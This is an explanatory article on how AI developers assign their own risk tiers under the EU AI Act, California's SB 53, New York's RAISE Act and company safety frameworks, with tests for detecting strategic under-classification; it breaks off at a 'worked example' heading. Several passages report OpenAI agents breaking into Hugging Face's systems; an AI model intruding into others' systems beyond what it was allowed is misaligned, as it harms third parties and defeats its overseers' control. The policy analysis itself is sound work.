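# Strategic under-classification when AI developers assign their own risk tier

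## Risk tiers and who assigns them

Strategic under-classification is the practice of placing something in a less demanding regulatory category than the rules, correctly applied, would give it, because the lower category saves the company money or time. It can occur wherever companies, rather than an authority, classify their products, workers, sites or models. Many rules for artificial intelligence divide AI systems and models into tiers by assessed risk, which determine the duties or safeguards that apply, and let the developer pick the tier. The leading developers have also written their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which define dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards that each level triggers.

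OpenAI had to make a choice of this kind in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical, which are levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

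If a model is rated High, OpenAI must secure it against theft and have protections against misuse ready before release. Large-scale use inside the company also requires protections against the model acting outside its instructions. If a model is rated Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not the company plans a release. Under the framework, OpenAI halts further development of such a model until it has specified standards for that level.

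OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of it as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Not all of the delay came from the tier, since a two-week pause in part of the training followed a separate incident in which OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 1 September OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) included a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands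 on the host machine. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September with restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI chose the stricter tier here, but it made that decision itself. A High rating would presumably have let it proceed with much the same precautions as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model it had rated High.

### Legal tiers in the European Union

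The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has developers classify both AI systems, which are products with an intended purpose, and the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on.

For systems, the tier that matters is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment and credit scoring, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk by default. Paragraph 3 of Article 6 opens a way out; the European Commission's *Article 6* entry in its online guide to the Act gives the wording. A listed system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

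- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, makes this judgement alone. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it. Formally, a system is presumed to belong in the stricter category unless the provider proves otherwise, but in practice the provider also judges its own proof, since nobody else has to accept it before the system goes on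 sale.

How much room the conditions leave depends on how phrases such as "materially influencing" are interpreted. The Commission gave its interpretation in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act, and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies several points that would close easy routes to the lower tier. Software that scores or ranks job candidates will typically be high-risk even if its maker sells it as an aid to human recruiters, while software that only structures CVs or spots duplicates may be exempt. A company cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting one function among several small tools, because the assessment covers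 their combined effect. A provider that markets a chatbot for every purpose cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so the exemption has no track record yet, and nobody can calculate its overturn rate, the share of checked classifications that are found to be wrong and changed. The delay also allows more products to stay outside the high-risk duties. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the start date, the duties don't apply to further units of the same model until the design changes significantly,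 although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Legislators kept the duty to register exempt systems, which they described as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they reduced what a provider must submit by deleting points 7 and 9 of Section B in Annex VIII. Point 7 had required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and point 9 had required the member states where the system is available. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, but its reasoning now stays in its own files until an authority requests it. This makes it harder for a competitor or a journalist to notice a weak justification.

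Another change affects AI inside regulated products, where the tier depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and under the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. This gives more weight to the provider's own description of its product. But a component whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component whatever the provider intended.

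Article 80, which the July amendment did not change, gives authorities the power to correct a provider's classification. A market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempt system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the system is found to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance within a set period, and a provider that fails to do so faces a fine. A provider that misclassified its system to circumvent the requirements is also liable to a fine for the misclassification itself. Article 99 caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information at €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher in each case. For small companies and, since July, mid-sized ones, the lower figure applies.

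The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, will often check the big model developers. Since the amendment, the Office alone has supervised most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and certain financial and law-enforcement uses. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint outside auditors. To force compliance, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

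Articles 51 and 52 set a different procedure for general-purpose models. The stricter tier is "systemic risk", which requires developers to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but it can be measured. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or of learning that it will. It may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model stays in the stricter tier. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

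These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore has less freedom in classifying a model than a system. It could misstate the compute figure it supplies, but once it has notified the Commission, the Commission decides whether to accept its argument against the classification.

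### Thresholds in California and New York

Two American states also use measurable thresholds to decide which developers their laws cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, with the amendments agreed after its passage, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

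A company has little discretion over its revenue or its compute, but it has more over how it rates its models' risk. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and the developers themselves write its thresholds and decide when a model has reached one. California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about risk. A company that rates a model one tier too low may have done neither if the criteria are loosely worded and its test results make the rating plausible.

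### Company tiers

So a developer's internal procedure matters even where there is a statute. OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests. The company sets a score for each test in advance that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as trials with human experts. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision, which the board may reverse. OpenAI acknowledges that its leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it.

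The decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on test scores alone, and the thresholds contain terms that reasonable people could apply differently, such as "many" systems and "reasonably hardened" targets. Much also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. A model that gets poor tools or too little time will look weaker than it is, so a company could keep a model in the lower tier by not trying very hard. OpenAI's policy addresses this by requiring testers to use the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The company also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

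In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the new laws. It has three numbered tiers for hacking, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top tier for hacking repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. But the document defines the harm at stake much more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also writes that when it could not rule out that some models had crossed a threshold, it treated them as having crossed it. The 7 August announcement about Astra was an example. However, OpenAI applies this presumption to itself and decides when its doubts are large enough to count.

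Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability thresholds to ascending AI Safety Levels. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons required the third level, which meant stronger defences against theft and misuse. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could elect directors, before going ahead. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company ran early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reached one. When a model had reached a level for misuse, an internal governance body had to accept a written argument for its safety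 before general release.

All three companies wrote their own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and ruled on the results. Under the AI Act, providers apply criteria that someone else drafted, whereas a company that writes its own criteria can also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework because, it said, the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also downgraded nuclear and radiological risk to a research area. OpenAI gave reasons for both changes, and in the same revision it made self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, a separate tracked category. Still, such a revision could reduce a model's obligations even if the model had not changed.

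This sort of movement over time is called classification drift. The term covers both self-assigned categories that slide towards less demanding ones and categories that stay the same while the risk grows. The second form is easy to overlook. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that the company adapts from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. That is sensible for one small update, but a long series of them could leave a model with a rating that nobody would give it if they assessed it afresh.

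### Telling strategy from honest error

Some developers assign the wrong tier strategically, while others do so by mistake because the Act is hard to apply. Article 80 attaches different consequences to the two. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) had 78 practitioners at a company of more than 100,000 employees classify AI systems with a web tool that turned the Act's rules into a sequence of questions. Eleven worked on their own real projects while the researchers watched, and 67 worked alone.

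Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these had trouble with the one about whether another EU product law requires an outside assessment of the product. In the smaller group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool. The researchers saw several practitioners misread key terms and arrive at the wrong tier, and they warned that people who are unsure may carry on with a doubtful answer. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which probably raised the tier they assigned.

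Schnitzer and colleagues give no error rate and do not count errors in each direction. A third of users reported difficulty, but that does not mean a third of systems were in the wrong tier. The study does show that employees misclassify systems even when they have definitions, worked examples and little obvious reason to bias their answers. A wrong classification is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Three tests can give better evidence, but all of them need many cases.

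Strategic classification should produce errors mostly towards the cheaper tier, while honest confusion should produce errors in both directions. The test has to compare error rates rather than counts, because the tiers can differ in size. Suppose that 100 systems out of 1,000 belong in the high-risk tier, and that companies honestly misjudge 10% of each group. The result is 10 under-classifications and 90 over-classifications. If an audit instead found 50 under-classifications and the same 90 over-classifications, over-classifications would still be more numerous, but companies would have misplaced half of the high-risk systems and only a tenth of the others. To calculate both rates, an authority must check systems in both tiers. Article 80 of the EU AI Act covers only systems whose providers claim the exemption from the high-risk tier, so nearly all the errors found under it will be under-classifications,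 whatever their cause. Badly drafted guidance can also skew errors towards the cheaper tier without any strategy, if it misleads everyone in that direction.

One way to look for strategic under-classification is to check whether cases bunch just below a tier threshold. This test works only for numerical thresholds, such as 10^25 operations or $500 million in revenue. If developers ignored the threshold, about as many models would fall slightly below it as slightly above. A cluster just below it, with a gap above, shows that developers are responding to the threshold, but not that anyone has lied. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 operations has lawfully avoided the stricter tier, and its model is correctly classified. Under-classification would require a false figure or a false argument, so an auditor who finds bunching must check the reported numbers against independent records.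 The test has little statistical power for frontier models because so few companies train them.

One test for strategic under-classification is whether companies change their classifications when incentives change. A higher fine or the start of inspections doesn't change the facts about existing products, so honest classifications should stay roughly the same. If companies suddenly move many products into the higher tier, cost probably influenced their earlier answers. Higher stakes also make honest people more careful, but care should reduce mistakes in both directions, whereas fear of a fine for under-classification should mostly reduce under-classification. The test is most reliable when it compares companies that face the new incentive with similar companies that don't. The AI Act will make such a comparison possible on 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties for Annex III uses begin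 and a lower classification starts to save companies money. The comparison will require a record of how companies described and classified their systems before that date.

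## Three views on who should assign the tier

People who debate who should assign the tier mostly agree that a developer gains by choosing a lower one. They disagree about how often developers act on that motive and about the downsides of taking the decision away from them. One camp would leave the choice with the developer and check it afterwards. Another would tie the tier to a number or a list of uses, to leave little room for judgment. A third wants someone outside the company to assign the tier, or at least confirm it. Most laws mix these approaches, and some people belong to more than one camp.

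### The developer classifies, with checks afterwards

EU product law rested on this view long before the AI Act. The preamble to Decision 768/2008, the template for EU rules on goods such as toys and machinery, says the manufacturer is best placed to assess whether a product conforms because it knows the design and production process in detail. Authorities then inspect goods that are already on sale. The AI Act's legislators kept this arrangement for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. They limited the role of professional certifiers, at least in an initial phase, because the certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different.

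The reasoning suits conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the requirements of its tier, better than the choice of tier. A manufacturer that assesses its own conformity badly still has all the duties of its tier, and an inspector can hold it to them, but a provider that wrongly claims an exemption escapes most of those duties and leaves an inspector much less documentation to examine.

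Still, the argument from knowledge applies to both decisions, and it is stronger for frontier models than for toys. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Assessors ask novices to simulate the core steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Such a trial requires access to the model before its release, expert biologists and tight security, and the developer is best placed to provide all three. The Forum also points out that developers specify the dangerous capabilities in advance. A company that commits to a definition before it sees the results has less room to adjust the definition to suit a finished model, although it can still revise its framework before the next one.

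Senator Scott Wiener built California's SB 53 on "trust, but verify", a phrase from the governor's expert working group that he used in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. With limited evidence, legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law has them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. The disclosures then inform later laws. On this account, self-classification is partly a way to learn what the permanent rules should be, and the study argues that SB 53 should not be the last word.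 New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation who has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53 for prescribing so little. As Brittney Gallagher summarises his argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. A statute that named particular tests and passing scores could be out of date after a release or two, and companies would then have to run tests that were no longer informative. Gallagher, who tracks changes to company safety policies for a watchdog called The Midas Project, concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't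 write the technical standards, but argues that the regulated companies shouldn't write them either.

Speed is another argument for this view. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier. An authority that had to approve models before release would have had to understand an unfamiliar model and rule on it in that time, or delay the release. Defenders of self-classification can fairly say that no existing agency has shown it could rule that quickly. But this pace also leaves little time for a check after release, because a model may be in wide use, or obsolete, by the time an authority reaches a finding.

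The strength of this view therefore depends on the checks, and the legislature weakened those in SB 53 before passing it. A California Assembly analysis records that amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The remaining checks were mainly published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A year after SB 53 passed, its sponsor, Wiener, and OpenAI, one of the main companies it covers, both thought it too weak. Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 bill, which would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reported in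 August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that the company now wanted a tougher version.

### Fixed triggers instead of judgement

Supporters of fixed triggers want a rule that leaves little to argue about. A company's revenue is in its accounts, and whether a product screens job applicants is usually clear from what the product does. Training compute is also fairly easy to calculate. For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, engineers multiply the number of parameters the model uses per token by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can check a developer's figure by calculating how many operations its chips could have performed. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations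 a second, running at 40% of their peak for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer that understated its compute would also have to falsify its chip and electricity records.

California's legislature included criteria in SB 53 for revising the law's definitions, which the California Department of Technology lists on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must prefer definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A developer's own judgement about dangerous capabilities does poorly on all three, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and the test results may take months to interpret.

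The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives another reason for the two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It argues that together they make the law's scope clear and narrow, so small companies don't have to work out whether they are dangerous. It lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended the 10^26 threshold. Supporters of triggers can tell people who would trust the developer that a company can't skew a number as easily as an opinion, and can tell those who want outside auditors that checking a number doesn't require a new profession.

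However, existing laws do not rely entirely on triggers. California's thresholds determine only which developers the law covers, and those developers still rate each model's risk. The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP goes further and imposes the duties of a tier. A regime that relied entirely on triggers would have to tie every safeguard to a number like these, and that number would need to closely reflect how dangerous a model is.

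Compute does not track danger closely, mainly because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of operations. The Reason Foundation, though it favours the narrow scope, warns that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, if a fixed level of ability takes 10^26 operations at the start, it takes 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/16) after *t* months. By December 2026, about 14 months after SB 53 was signed in September 2025, the figure would be roughly 5.5 × 10^25. A developer could then reach the ability that legislators had in mind with little more than half the compute and fall outside the law. The compute needed would fall to a tenth after about 53 months, or after about 15 months if efficiency improved sixfold each year.

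Work done after the first stage of training widens the gap between a model's training compute and its capabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds, can greatly improve its coding or hacking for a modest addition to the total compute. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or give a finished model better tools and more time to work on each problem, neither of which adds to training compute. Two models with the same compute figure can therefore belong in different tiers, and a model's tier can change after its compute figure is final.

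Until December 2026 outsiders could only guess how far this had gone, because the leading companies kept their training compute secret. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts those later stages, so Anthropic's statement uses roughly the same measure as the law.

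Most of those models were therefore not "frontier models" under California's SB 53. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, so Anthropic had no legal duty to publish one for most of its 2026 releases, whatever the models could do. The law also doesn't require a large developer's risk framework to cover models that aren't frontier models, so Anthropic could lawfully have left them out of the framework that the state can enforce.

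A developer falls under SB 53 if it trains even one model with more than 10^26 operations. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov noted that a claim about "most" of Anthropic's models is consistent with the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, exceeding that threshold. If any model did, Anthropic is a covered developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But an equally efficient competitor that never trained anything so large would have no duties under the law, even with billions of dollars in revenue and a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and will have the same gap. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of the models that California's misses, though Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

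This is classification drift of the less visible kind, in which the category stays the same while the risk grows. It is not under-classification, because the law, correctly applied, put Anthropic's models in that category. There is also no sign that Anthropic trained its models efficiently to avoid regulation. Efficient training saves money anyway, and the company asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation of the request. Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'. He also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had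 left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. The state's explanation, as Pho reported it, was that the incident fell short of the reporting threshold. That need not mean a compute threshold, because SB 53 also limits reportable incidents by the kind of harm they cause.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that anyone can verify a compute threshold. Outside analysts had typically overestimated Anthropic's figures. An inspector with access to the company's records could have done better, but the regime would then depend on access, much as an audit does.

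David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. He wrote in October that a draft federal bill from Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). By the end of November he had added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that the 10^27 figure was at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. His worry about small companies still holds, because more of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations as training gets cheaper. Any compute threshold low enough to cover an efficient leading developer will eventually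 cover companies that are years behind. Adding a revenue threshold would spare most of those companies, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

A threshold could instead use a quantity closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is one in ten, its loss is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A better algorithm lowers the loss at the same compute, so a limit based on loss would not become outdated as the 10^26 threshold has. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response and was open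 to shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A loss limit would therefore miss everything a model gains from that stage, including much of its coding skill. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text to compare their results.

Legislators could update the threshold, and California's legislators planned for that. But the Assembly analysis shows that they also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The Department of Technology now makes annual recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law for each change. A trigger regime replaces disputes over individual models with one political dispute over the threshold, and under this procedure the old threshold stays in force until that dispute ends.

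### Someone else classifies, or confirms

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, criticised the AI Act in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) for relying too heavily on self-regulation and self-certification, with weak oversight and wide exceptions. She traced these features to lobbying by large technology companies and member states. Her concern applies to the high-risk tier, where providers assess for themselves whether they are exempt and, if they accept the tier, usually certify their own compliance. Defenders of the Act can point to the register of exempt systems and the authorities' power to overturn an exemption, but these safeguards depend on someone reviewing the exemptions that providers claim.

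In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher argument about frontier developers. Their paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster. They argue that an honest estimate of total risk would scare off investors and invite regulation, so companies are under pressure to avoid one "in plausibly deniable ways". They quote the companies' frameworks and insert the words they think are missing, changing Google DeepMind's reference to models that pose risks of severe harm, for example, to models that "we assess to" pose them. A test sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, they argue, but companies treat a low score as proof that the model belongs in the lower tier. Much of this is inference about motives, and outside testers would face the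 same limits of measurement, though they would not have a product whose release depended on the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which has authors from more than two dozen organisations, makes the most detailed proposal for outside confirmation. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The company would still assign the tier first. An auditor would then examine the evidence for it and publish a conclusion, as accountants do for financial statements that a company has prepared.

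Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
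- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, and is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

So by the proposal's own account, no audit available today can rule out deliberate deception by a developer. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 could still expose careless testing or unsupported conclusions, which may be more common than deception.

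They ask for access to a model's internals, its training process, the allocation of compute, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. Each would help with a tier decision. Suppose a company rates a model below its threshold for hacking. Test records would show whether staff gave the model good tools and enough time, and compute records would show whether the company spent much less on those tests than on earlier ones. Minutes could show that an internal safety committee recommended the higher tier and management overruled it. To protect trade secrets, some auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

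Brundage and colleagues also try to keep audit findings up to date. Each audit would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them failed. Periodic deep reviews would cover slow-moving matters such as governance, and a new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review. Automated monitoring would check for changes between reviews. Brundage and colleagues define a "frontier" model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition changes as the technology advances, but a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will meet it.

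Ball is among the listed authors, though the paper warns that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Opposing standards written by legislators is consistent with wanting auditors to check what companies say, because who writes the criteria and who applies them are separate issues. Gallagher focuses on who writes them. If a company's framework is loose enough, an auditor will find that the company followed it, and the public will learn little. She points to financial reporting, where a private expert board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI called regulatory markets. A government would define the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

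California has moved towards this position. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on recommendations that the state published in November 2026. They say that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only proposals, and two recent Californian laws on auditing require much less (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither obliges a developer to be audited.

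People who prefer self-classification reply that outsiders know less and work more slowly, and that giving more people access to confidential information about a model increases the security risk. Supporters of audits accept part of this, which is why Brundage and colleagues focus so much on secure access and training more auditors. Some developers now accept outside scrutiny too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) says that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This access would still be voluntary, and the company could presumably withdraw it.

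### Where the disagreement is about facts

People would disagree less about this if they knew how self-classification works in practice. It is unclear, for example, whether incentives push classifications down on balance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". In the same account, which Gallagher quotes, he said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Companies also have reasons to choose the higher tier. They may fear liability after an accident or want to look responsible to customers and regulators. If these reasons roughly offset the savings from a lower tier, most errors will be honest mistakes, and clearer guidance would do more good than an auditor.

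People also disagree about whether unchecked classifications drift. A compute threshold certainly does, and in the same direction for as long as training becomes more efficient. A company's judgement might keep up with the technology better than a number in a statute, as Ball's argument implies, or it might become a little more lenient with each release because the last one caused no trouble. Finding out which happens would require records of how the same kinds of product were classified over many years, and frontier developers have only a few years of such decisions.

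Self-classification with later checks assumes that realistic audits and fines deter under-classification. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance that a classification is checked and overturned multiplied by the loss that follows. A company with a one-in-twenty chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation faces an expected penalty of $50,000. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Reputational damage could be much larger than the fine, but it also depends on someone finding the error. Fixed triggers need deterrence too, because developers report their own compute.

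Outside classification is worthwhile only if the outsiders stay independent. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. Auditors can depend on companies in other ways too. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The pool of experts is also small. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined Anthropic, and Ball, one of its advisers, had joined OpenAI.

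## What a developer gains and loses by choosing a lower tier

A developer that cares only about money will choose the lower tier when the saving exceeds the expected penalty. Let C be the cost that the lower tier saves, *p* the chance that an outside body checks the classification, and *q* the chance that the check overturns it. F is the fine, and R is whatever else the company then loses, such as the cost of remedies and the trust of its customers. The lower tier pays when

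C > *p* × *q* × (F + R)

The relevant *p* is the chance of a check for companies that claim the lower tier, which can be much higher than the average across all companies. In the mathematical model of costly audits in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the authority sets a separate audit probability for each category that a company can report. Suppose that ten of 100 companies claim an exemption and the authority can make five checks. If it picks from all 100 at random, each company claiming an exemption has a 5% chance of a check. If it checks only those ten, the chance rises to 50%, but the authority learns nothing about whether any of the other 90 could have claimed an exemption.

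R depends partly on whether the company has to give back what it saved. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a party that loses its whole gain and pays a penalty if an auditor catches it misreporting. If honest and dishonest reports cost the same to prepare, misreporting is no longer profitable once the chance of detection times the sum of the gain and the penalty is at least as large as the gain. This is the inequality above with C included in R. The assumption that the whole gain is lost fits a provider that skipped the paperwork for a high-risk system and later has to complete it, but not a developer that released a model two weeks early, because a later reclassification doesn't cancel the sales it has already made.

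### A worked example

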